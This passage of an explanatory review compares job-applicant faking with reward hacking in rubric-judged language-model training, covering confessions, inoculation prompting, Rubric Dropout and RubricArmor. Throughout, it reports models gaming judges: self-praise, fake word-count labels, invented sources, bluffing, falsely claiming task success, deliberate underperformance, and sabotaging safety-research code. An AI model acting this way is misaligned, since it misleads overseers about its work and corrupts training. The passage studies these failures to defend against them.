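The first three rows add up to 145 mentions of follow-up questions as a reason to fake, compared with 69 as a reason to tell the truth. But 27 of the 30 candidates gave at least one reason to fake, and 27 gave at least one to tell the truth, so at least 24 must have given both. Different follow-up questions could therefore push the same candidate toward faking or toward the truth. Candidates who had started to fake rarely admitted it when the interviewer asked for more, and instead kept their story plausible and consistent. Hagemeister and Venz conclude that never asking follow-up questions is a license to fake, but that asking them doesn't guarantee truthful answers.

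### Written details from 16,304 applicants

Written questionnaires give a different result. In *Tell Me Some More*, Levashina, Morgeson and Campion (2012) studied 16,304 applicants for entry-level professional jobs with the US government, who filled in an 88-item life-history questionnaire. For 35 items, applicants had to back up their rating in writing. For example, they rated how often they had read about other cultures, and anyone who answered above "never" had to list the cultures and what they had read.

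The researchers added one experimental item to each applicant's questionnaire, drawn at random from eight versions. These were four questions, each asked with and without a demand for details. Two of the questions were checkable in principle, such as how many new coworkers the applicant had helped to settle in during the past year. The other two, such as how often others relied on the applicant's guidance in stressful situations, were not.

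| Average rating (1 to 5) | No details required | Details required | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable questions | 3.56 | 3.44 | 0.09 |
| Uncheckable questions | 4.09 | 3.85 | 0.27 |

Across all four questions, requiring details lowered the ratings by a *d* of 0.16. In points on the rating scale, the effect was twice as large on uncheckable questions as on checkable ones (0.24 against 0.12). In *d* it was three times as large, because the answers to checkable questions varied more, which makes their *d* smaller.

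Ratings on checkable questions were also lower by 0.43 overall. Levashina and colleagues attribute this to accountability. Lying about something a former boss could check is a more serious deception, and the employer can detect it and act on it. Asking for details adds little accountability to these questions, but it makes an uncheckable claim riskier because the applicant has to give names and events that someone could follow up. The wording of the questions may also have contributed, since one of the checkable questions covered only the past year, which would lower honest answers too.

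Earlier laboratory studies had found that requiring details lowered scores on life-history questions by 0.70 to 0.80. The effect may have been smaller among the government applicants because they had already read a warning that the employer might verify their answers, and so were faking less. The earlier researchers had also tended to require details on the more checkable questions, so their estimates may combine the two effects. In the government data, comparing checkable questions that required details with uncheckable ones that didn't gives a *d* of about 0.60, and requiring details accounts for less than half of that.

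Lower ratings don't prove that applicants answered more honestly. On an item like the one about other cultures, an applicant could avoid the writing by answering "never", so some of the drop may reflect tiredness or trouble remembering examples. In one of the earlier studies, however, people's ability to recall specific events did not explain their lower scores. The government study had no data on later job performance, and an earlier study of students found that requiring details had little practical effect on how well the questionnaire predicted performance. Requiring details also didn't deter some applicants, such as those who claimed to use the nonexistent Wentzel Technique and left the space for details blank.

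Requiring details made self-ratings depend only very slightly more on verbal ability, so it did little to turn the questionnaire into a writing test. An applicant one standard deviation higher in verbal ability rated themselves about 0.06 points higher when the item required details and 0.02 points higher when it didn't.

### What the details are worth

The two experiments may have produced different results because extra detail could help applicants only in the interview. Interviewers rate the details as part of the answer, so each probe is another chance to impress. In the questionnaire, the score came from the rating the applicant chose, so the written details earned no points and could only expose an exaggeration. Timing also matters, because the questionnaire applicants knew they would have to give details when they chose a rating and could pick a lower one, while the interview candidates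 had already committed to a story.

A request for more detail can therefore give applicants a hint about what earns credit or require them to support their claims. Rubric-based training is closer to the interview, because the judge grades the whole answer and any added detail may satisfy another criterion. Most of what restrains applicants is also missing. There is no former employer to call to check a policy's answer, and the policy can add a plausible name, date or calculation in a few words.

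So a demand for details should make a policy more accurate only if someone checks the details and the result affects the score. If the judge accepts an invented calculation of the water heater's running cost as readily as a correct one, the demand trains the policy to write calculations, whether or not they are correct. This would reverse the pattern among applicants, for whom requiring details helped most on claims that nobody could check. Both predictions are inferences from how training works, but experiments on a simpler kind of reward support the first.

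### Paying for evidence that a program checks

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, gave small language models a choice between an easy claim and a demanding one. In one version, the model reads a short Python function and decides whether it is correct. If it answers "correct", it receives a fixed reward $b$ without any check, so bluffing about a buggy function is always rewarded. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and it receives a reward $r$ only if a program confirms the failure.

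If the model's evidence holds up with probability $p$, honesty on buggy functions should survive training when

$$p\,r > b$$

One of the models found a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts. If the bluff earns 1 point, valid evidence must earn more than 1/0.735, or about 1.36 points. Rewarding both equally would train the model to bluff, even though it can usually find the bug.

The researchers tested the rule on two models that checked code, on logic puzzles of two difficulty levels, and on school math problems where the easy option was "I don't know". They measured honesty as the share of relevant cases in which the model takes the demanding option, and counted a final level of 20% or below as a collapse. No run where $pr$ exceeded $b$ collapsed. The rule is less exact when $pr$ starts below $b$, because $p$ changes during training. Rewarding checked evidence also makes the evidence better,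 so a run that starts slightly below the threshold can rise above it before bluffing takes over.

To isolate the effect of checking, Bottman and Oblomkov compared it with rewarding evidence by lottery, without anyone looking at the evidence. The chance of a reward equaled the model's initial success rate, so the expected reward started out the same. On the easier logic puzzles, with $pr/b$ at 0.95, all four runs with checking recovered from an early dip and ended between 68% and 85% honest, while all four lottery runs collapsed. This is the closest available test of the difference between demanding evidence and checking it.

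Rewarding evidence too heavily also causes problems. When $pr$ was three times $b$, the two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of the correct functions as correct, because the habit of answering "buggy" had spread to functions without bugs. A developer also can't infer what a model knows from its answers. On the easier puzzles, a simple classifier could still recover the right answer from the model's internal activity after honesty had collapsed.

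These models chose between two verdicts, and an exact program did the checking. A language model that checks citations or facts against a source will make mistakes, and training could reward evidence that exploits them. Suppose a policy can find a genuine source for a claim 40% of the time, and the judge accepts every genuine source but also 60% of invented ones. Inventing a source gets a higher average reward than looking for a real one. Looking for a real source would get the higher reward only if the judge accepted fewer than 40% of invented ones, and that threshold is lower for claims that are harder to support.

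### Answers that vouch for themselves

A policy can also give the judge assurances instead of evidence. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe seeing this at Meta while training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, with a language model judging each answer against a rubric. Early in the project, the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave those answers undeserved credit. Unlike in the CHERRL experiments, the researchers had not planted a bonus for self-praise.

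The team trained the judge on human experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with experts from 0.515 to 0.728 on a combined measure of precision and recall. They also added two criteria to every rubric. The response had to be clean, without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and complete, with its last sentence intact. He and colleagues report that these criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, and that self-praise and overlong answers returned when they left the criteria out. They give examples but no counts.

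The scoring rule probably helped. An answer earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a single boast that the judge detected reduced the reward to 0. In a weighted sum with ten equal criteria, the same boast would lose only a tenth of the reward, and the policy might still gain overall if it got the judge to wrongly credit two other criteria. The fix also depended on someone spotting the trick first, like a rule for interviewers to ignore one particular line that candidates have been using.

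Judges can also be swayed by confident language when nobody has trained a model to exploit them. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 recorded attempts by AI agents at customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or processing a return. The agents ran on eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A program checked whether each attempt had left the customer's records in the right state, and 1,730 had not. Advani sorted these failures by whether the agent's last message claimed success.

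| Type of task | Failed attempts | Falsely claimed success | Acknowledged failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the telecom tasks, a simulated customer could check whether the problem was fixed. In the other two, only the agent had access to the records. The contrast resembles the lower ratings that applicants gave themselves on checkable questions, but it doesn't show that the agents were more careful because they expected a check. The customer may have told the agent that the phone still didn't work. The telecom tasks also differed in other ways, and Advani notes that more settings of this kind are needed to establish the cause.

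Five language models then judged a sample of the attempts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even with the full specification of the task. Judges were much more likely to consider a task complete if the agent used phrases like "successfully" or "has been processed", whether or not it was complete. This confident language can't be the only reason for the judges' poor results, though Advani blames it, because they still scored no higher than 0.65 in some tests that removed the agent's last message or everything the agent had written. A developer who removes this language therefore also needs a judge that can tell from the rest of the record whether the task was done.

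### Asking for an admission

A developer can ask a model what is wrong with its answer instead of asking it to defend the answer. Models sometimes admit failure without a special reward for doing so, but ordinary training doesn't keep them doing it reliably. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that had learned from examples to report its failures on an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only correct solutions, and repeated the procedure 20 times.

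The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted varied much more, from 26% to 90%. The average admission rate was 63%, close to the original model's 68%, so training didn't consistently teach the models to hide mistakes, and how often they did so depended largely on chance. In the most extreme of eight further tests, Feng and colleagues continued training ten times from the same saved midpoint, changing only the randomness in the model's later answers. The final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

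The use of a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", varied just as widely when nothing in the prompt determined whether to include it. When a marker in the prompt did signal this, 19 of 20 models ended training with perfect compliance. This suggests that the problem is less about dishonesty than about any behavior that the reward and the instructions leave open. Telling the model that a checker had rejected its attempt did not make its admissions more consistent, but supplying the first few words of an admission had a larger effect.

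OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward the admission separately, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a request for a "confession", a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate judge scores the report only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer.

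The separation removes a motive that kept Hagemeister and Venz's candidates faking, since a candidate who confesses in an interview may lose the job. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to an anonymous tip line where a model can report itself and still keep the reward it got by cheating. In its example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a hack, so hacking has the higher expected reward. If a denial afterwards would also fool the judge half the time, but an honest admission would satisfy it 90% of the time (an invented figure), the model does better to confess.

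| Expected reward after a hack | Deny it | Admit it |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| For the confession | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total with separate rewards | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Total if admitting forfeits the answer's reward | 1.0 | 0.9 |

A model gets more reward by admitting the hack only if it keeps its reward for the answer. Even if the judge is easy to fool, it must accept true admissions more often than false denials. Barak and colleagues think this is likely because a judge can more easily confirm a fault that the report points out than search the whole answer for faults. The method could break down if a model became good enough at predicting which denials the judge would accept, since it might then do just as well by lying.

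To stress-test the idea, the researchers trained a model using a weak judge to score both its answers and its confessions. The model had to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge's verdicts on the answers became less accurate while the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures to comply. Much like the boasts in the Meta experiment, the labels were claims of compliance that the judge didn't check, but the model withdrew them in its confessions, where it was rewarded for honesty.

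In tests designed to provoke various kinds of misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That appears to be a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it misbehaved in a fifth of them, it would have failed to confess about 22% of the time it misbehaved. According to OpenAI, the model missed most of these confessions because it was really confused, for example by ambiguous instructions. After a later version of the training, it confessed more often on most tests but apparently less often on one, where it deliberately answers badly to avoid a consequence of scoring well. In many of those cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't admit why.

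Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with reading the model's written reasoning. In many tests, a monitor that saw the confession did worse than one that saw the reasoning, though in some tests the confession helped. Some of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which confessions aren't designed to reveal because they report broken instructions. But confessions also work when a model writes no reasoning.

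Training a model to confess could still change how it answers, because the same network produces both the confession and the answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small add-on that is switched off while the main model answers. The paper also describes earlier work in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes became more likely to reveal hidden objectives.

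Confessions are useful for showing developers what to fix, but they don't stop a model from gaming its score. If they are rewarded separately, they don't reduce the reward for gaming either. In rubric-based training, they should work best on tricks like false word counts, where the instruction is explicit and the model can recognize the violation. They are less likely to reveal the half-met criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues found. A model that has never seen the rubric may have no information that a criterion required the appliance's running cost as well as its name, so it could honestly report that it had answered the question.

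## Warnings and hidden scoring keys

Employers also try to limit faking by warning applicants beforehand that it is risky, or by not revealing which answers earn points. Both methods are cheap and work through applicants' beliefs, which have no direct counterpart in a language model's training algorithm.

### How well warnings work

In the most common kind of warning, an employer tells applicants that it can detect faking and will reject anyone it catches. Liu (2020), in *Once Dishonest, Always Dishonest?*, calls the first part identification and the second part consequence. Researchers have also tried appealing to applicants' morals and explaining why honesty is in their own interest.

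*Comparing the Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests* (Moon, Daljeet and colleagues, 2025) pooled 34 studies and found that warnings reduced faking by a *d* of 0.31 on average. It classified warnings by whether they target the ability, the motivation or the opportunity to fake, which are close to the three factors in Levashina and Campion's formula. Warnings that targeted all three reduced faking the most, by 0.36, but this was barely above the average.

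If warnings worked this well in hiring, they would cancel about half of the 0.59 by which people raise their conscientiousness scores when a job is at stake. They probably work less well there, since Moon and colleagues found the weakest effects in recruitment settings and among people who weren't university students. Results also varied so much that Moon and colleagues expect every type of warning to fail in some contexts.

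### Threats and appeals in a military trial

Feeney, Goffin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment*, tested warnings on 466 trainees in the Canadian Armed Forces. Most of the trainees answered a personality test as if they were applying to join, after one of four messages:

- The traditional warning, modeled on the one the forces already used, was that recruiters would verify answers and could disqualify anyone who was dishonest.
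- The immediate warning included examples of questions that detect faking. Recruiters might also call the trainee's references, and a suspected faker would have to defend each answer to an officer.
- The future warning was that an officer would compare the answers with the trainee's behavior during training, and that faking could lead to an unsuitable posting and fewer promotions.
- For the moral appeal, trainees imagined a deadly attack that a careless intelligence officer had failed to report, after getting the post by faking.

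| Message | Conscientiousness (1 to 5) | Extreme favorable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional warning | 3.80 | 11.3 |
| Immediate warning | 3.58 | 7.9 |
| Future warning | 3.76 | 12.4 |
| Moral appeal | 3.74 | 11.7 |
| No warning | 3.77 | 14.2 |

Only the immediate warning lowered conscientiousness scores, and it did not significantly affect extraversion or emotional stability. It didn't make trainees more anxious or make them think the test was less fair. Feeney and colleagues conclude that employers should emphasize quick, believable checks, and that researchers have little reason to keep studying gentler messages. An earlier experiment they cite did find a small effect (0.23) from telling people that answering dishonestly is wrong.

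The trainees who got no warning are an awkward comparison group because they also skipped the role-play and were told to answer honestly. Their average of 3.77 is therefore an estimate of the honest score. By that standard, the trainees who got the other three messages hardly faked, and those who got the immediate warning described themselves as less conscientious than honest people do, by a *d* of about 0.4. The warning may have made them too modest rather than more truthful. The researchers also assigned messages to whole classes, and with only 13 classes, differences between them could account for some of the results.

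### Warning only the suspects

An employer can limit the warning to applicants who seem to be faking. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the Efficacy of a New Procedure for Reducing Faking*, proposed that a computer identify suspected fakers early in the test, warn them, and let them correct their answers. According to The Plainsman's *Lying to get the job just got harder* (2013), the computer checks scores nearly 25% of the way through the test, and applicants whose scores are obviously too high see the warning and start again.

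Fan and colleagues first tried this on 157 people competing for ten staff jobs at a Chinese university, and warned only those suspected of faking. The suspected fakers' scores would probably fall somewhat on a second try even without a warning. So in a second study, with 386 students applying to join a popular student organization, the researchers chose at random who got the warning and who got a neutral message. They describe the results as showing "some promise".

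Errors in the detector weaken the method. *Emotional Reactions to a Middle Warning Message* (2018) describes evidence that a warning in the middle of a test makes fakers' scores more accurate but honest people's scores less accurate. If a lie scale flags 180 fakers and 70 honest people, warning everyone flagged would therefore make the 70 honest people's scores less accurate.

People who have cheated before may still respond to warnings. Liu studied 733 applicants to graduate programs in China and found that those who had cheated on the entrance exam responded to a warning on a later personality test much as the others did.

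When extreme answers were spreading among applicants at the US retailer, the company added a pop-up warning for those who gave such answers on the first page, according to NeoAcademic. Landers, Sackett and Tuzinski found that the warnings slowed the spread. But Feeney and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that warnings lose their effect on people who take the test repeatedly. This suggests that warnings may also lose their effect in training, where a policy would get the same one many thousands of times.

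### Telling a model not to exploit its judge

A warning can deter an applicant even if the employer never checks anything. Suppose the applicant expects to gain $g$ from faking successfully and to lose $L$ if caught, and believes the chance of getting caught is $q$. Faking seems worthwhile if

$$(1-q)\,g > q\,L$$

A convincing warning raises the applicant's estimates of $q$, the chance of being caught, and $L$, the loss if caught. If $L$ equals $g$, the gain from undetected faking, the warning deters faking once the applicant believes that detection is more likely than not.

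For a model, the closest counterpart to a warning is an instruction in the prompt not to exploit the judge. Suppose a developer adds this instruction to every prompt but leaves the scoring unchanged. In a group of 16 answers, 15 follow the instruction and score 11/14, while one exploits the judge and scores 14/14. GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. Because following the instruction earns no extra points, training makes the exploit more likely even when the instruction is present, and so trains the policy to ignore it.

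The instruction could still delay the problem by making the exploit rare at first. If it reduced the exploit's frequency from 10% to 1% of answers, the share of 16-answer groups with at least one exploit would fall from 81% to 15%. In two of the CHERRL settings, the policy never exploited the planted bonus, perhaps because the feature it rewarded was so rare. An instruction that made an exploit equally rare might prevent exploitation for a whole training run.

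A penalty would give the policy a training signal against the exploit. If a detector catches the exploit with probability $c$ and the developer subtracts $P$ from the score when it does, the exploit scores lower on average when $cP$ is greater than the 3/14 it gains. With a detector that catches 30% of exploits, the penalty has to be more than 0.71. But the penalty would then change the policy's behavior even without the instruction, and would also reward exploits that the detector misses. All of this is inference from how the algorithm works.

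Experiments on models that have finished training show that instructions have some effect but are unreliable. GPT-5 often cheated on Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks despite instructions to leave the tests alone, though stricter wording greatly reduced its cheating on some of the tasks. These experiments don't show whether a model's obedience would survive further training that rewards cheating. Feng and colleagues' arithmetic models kept using a harmless phrase when a marker in the prompt called for it, but the reward neither favored nor penalized that phrase, whereas a model can earn more reward by disobeying an instruction not to exploit the judge.

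### Giving permission instead

Some researchers do the opposite and tell the model during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable, a method they call inoculation prompting. It is meant to limit what the model learns from exploiting the scoring, not to stop the exploiting. A model that cheats after being told not to is practicing disobedience, and may become less trustworthy in other ways. If the prompt allows the exploit, the same behavior is consistent with following instructions. The developer removes the permission after training.

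In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, such as by sabotaging code for safety research. Changing one line of the training prompt to present the cheating as acceptable reduced this wider misbehavior by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time in training.

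Inoculation therefore doesn't make the training score more meaningful. A policy that pads its medical answers to score higher with a judge would presumably pad them just as much with permission. The experiment used programming tasks with automatic scoring, so it didn't test whether the benefit extends to rubrics and judges. Hiring has no obvious equivalent, since telling applicants to lie would only make them lie more.

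### What applicants believe about scoring

Many applicants fake less effectively than they could because they misunderstand the test. For *What is in Applicants' Minds When They Fill Out a Personality Test?*, König, Merz and Trauffer (2012) interviewed 23 people, including some real applicants who had just taken a personality test. Interviewees thought the employer might look for consistent answers, a particular profile, or a preference for middle or extreme options, and those who faked adjusted their answers accordingly. Some answered honestly because they wrongly believed testers could catch fakers.

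König, Jansen and Lüscher Mathieu (2017), in *What if applicants knew how personality tests are scored?*, asked 187 Swiss management assistants to take a personality test as if applying for an advertised job, with a prize of 50 francs for the best 5%. Half of them first read that the score for a trait is simply the average of its items, after reversing the negative ones. The rest read about other kinds of tests. Half an hour later, everyone took the test again and answered honestly.

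The explanation increased faking by a *d* of 0.48 on conscientiousness, 0.31 on extraversion and 0.30 on agreeableness. The effects on emotional stability and openness were smaller and not statistically significant. Both groups had already read that "strongly agree" is the best answer for a desirable trait, so the effect might be larger in people who know nothing about the scoring. Still, only 13% of the informed group reached the maximum score for conscientiousness, compared with 2% of the others, so something besides ignorance of the scoring, perhaps conscience, limited their faking.

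### Keys that common sense can't predict

An employer can also use a scoring key that applicants can't work out. *Faking Biodata Tests* (Kluger, Reilly and Russell, 1991) compared two ways of scoring life-history questionnaires. With item keying, points rise steadily from the least to the most desirable answer. With option keying, each answer gets its own weight, based on how well people who gave that answer performed in the job. Posing as an applicant raised scores much less with option keying.

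An invented key for the question about books shows why.

| Books read in the last six months | Item key | Option key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 |
| 1 or 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 to 10 | 4 | 1 |
| More than 10 | 5 | −1 |

Someone who has read four books but claims a dozen gains two points under the item key but loses three under the option key. The employer needs performance data from many workers to set such weights, because weights based on a small sample may reflect chance. The protection also disappears if someone leaks the key.

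A policy in training can learn the key from its scores, without a leak. If its 16 answers to this question were spread over the five options, the ones with "3 to 5" would score highest and become more likely. After enough repetitions, the policy would nearly always choose that option. A strange key is therefore much less of an obstacle to the policy than to an applicant, who has to guess from common sense.

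Rubrics differ from one prompt to the next, so a policy can't memorize a single scoring key for all of them, but it can learn what they have in common. Yang and colleagues, who developed Rubric Dropout, note that generic criteria such as "uses clear language" and "well-organized" recur across many prompts. If a tidy bulleted summary satisfies the judge on "well-organized", it earns those points almost everywhere the criterion appears, regardless of the answer's content. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the policies increasingly wrote as if they could see the rubric.

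### Leaving out criteria at random

Rubric Dropout makes the key less predictable. At each training step, it removes a random share of a rubric's criteria and scores the answers on the rest:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,s_k}{\sum_k m_k\,w_k}$$

For criterion $k$, $w_k$ is the weight, $s_k$ is 1 if the judge accepts the criterion and 0 if not, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if not. At least three criteria count at each step. The judge still grades the whole rubric in a single request, so the method adds no grading costs.

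All 16 answers to a prompt share the same selection of criteria, called a mask, so that their scores are comparable. Suppose an answer meets criteria worth 5, 2 and 2 points but misses one worth 3. It scores 9/9 if the mask removes the criterion it missed, but 4/7 if the mask removes the 5-point criterion. With separate masks, two identical answers could get these two scores, and training would favor one over the other. With a shared mask, the denominator is the same for the whole group and cancels out of the advantage.

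Dropout doesn't change which answers have the higher score on average, before the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. It changes how steady their lead is. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the variance of an answer's lead over its group is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2$$

where $d_k$ is its lead on criterion $k$, in points. Suppose one answer is ahead by 4 points on a single criterion, and another is ahead by 1 point on each of four. With $f$ at 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first leads by either 4 or 0, a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of only 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks aimed at a single criterion more than it slows broad improvement. They regard this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

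They repeated their untreated medical and science runs with dropout, keeping the same judges. The table gives the average reference score late in training, over steps 400 to 600.

| Subject | Policy size (parameters) | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine | 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine | 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
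| Science | 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The biggest policy made the largest gain, 7 points on science. This gain came mostly from criteria that were hard to meet. For example, the stronger judge's acceptance rate rose from 42% to 56% for criteria about comparisons, but only from 60% to 63% for criteria about giving examples. Scores on the policies' own training prompts hardly changed.

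Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the science run with the largest policy, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropped and 16.4 with 50% dropped. Even the best setting therefore prevented only about a quarter of the fall. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, especially in medicine (31.5% against 31.2%). A developer who stopped each run at its peak would gain little from dropout, but finding the peak requires a stronger judge or some other reliable signal.

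The smaller gains may be due to chance, because nearly every setting was run only once. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter policy on medicine, which was run twice with 50% of the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other averaged 23.1, no better than without dropout. In medicine, the effect of dropping more criteria was irregular. The biggest policy scored lower at 40% (28.5) than at 30% or 50%, and it averaged 27.7 at 60%. The science gains of 6 to 7 points are more convincing, though those runs weren't repeated either.

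### Criteria that repeat each other

Dropping half of the criteria removes much less than half of the incentive, because many criteria overlap. For example, one medical rubric about the age at which children commonly get a certain elbow injury has three criteria on how rare the injury becomes in older children. If each criterion drops out with probability 0.5, all three drop out only 12.5% of the time. In a sample of saved science answers, dropping half the criteria at random reduced the variation in scores by only 20%.

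Yang and colleagues therefore also tried Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and policy size. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from the medical policy with repeated runs, and compares the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, Block Dropout did 1.1 points worse.

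Neither version addresses a style that makes the judge more generous on every criterion. An applicant who exaggerates on all 50 items of a questionnaire does just as well if the employer scores a random 25 of them. Similarly, a policy that has learned such a style will be rewarded under any mask. This could explain some of the decline that remained, though nobody has shown that it does.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

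Developers can also change what the criteria require. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) use a language model during training to compare answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy and turn the differences it finds into new criteria. If the policy starts to pad its answers, a comparison could reveal this and produce a criterion against padding. Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics, on several benchmarks.

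Revising a rubric during training is similar to an employer revising its questions after hearing what applicants have been telling one another. The revision can address tricks that nobody foresaw, but only after they have appeared, and only if the model that compares the answers identifies them as faults. If that model is biased toward long, tidy answers, it may write criteria that reward length and tidiness. A changing rubric also makes the training score harder to interpret, because a rise or fall may come from the new criteria rather than the answers.

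### Repairing it beforehand

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method for finding a rubric's weaknesses before training starts. One language model acts as an attacker and tries to write a bad answer that earns full marks. For a question about the capital of France, the first rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets a perfect score.

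An attack succeeds only if the judge gives the answer full marks and a separate quality judge confirms a serious fault. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The attacker then tries again, for up to seven rounds or until three in a row produce no accepted revision.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written in a single step identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers. The repaired rubrics had hardly more criteria than before, so the improvement came from better criteria.

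They also trained three small policies on the rubrics. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions.

| Policy | Untrained | Unrepaired rubrics | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.4% |

With the adjustment for length, a policy that only learned to pad its answers should gain little. But the evidence about reward hacking is indirect. The researchers did not report how far training and reference scores diverged during training, whereas Yang and colleagues did for Rubric Dropout. An attacker with seven tries may also miss exploits that a policy would find over hundreds of thousands of answers. A mistake by the quality judge can also end up in the revised rubric.

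A repaired rubric is still a fixed key during training, so the policy can learn it from its scores. Because repair only changes what the criteria require, a developer could add Rubric Dropout to vary which criteria count at each step. Neither method corrects a judge that gives credit for half-met criteria, although clearer criteria may make that mistake less likely.
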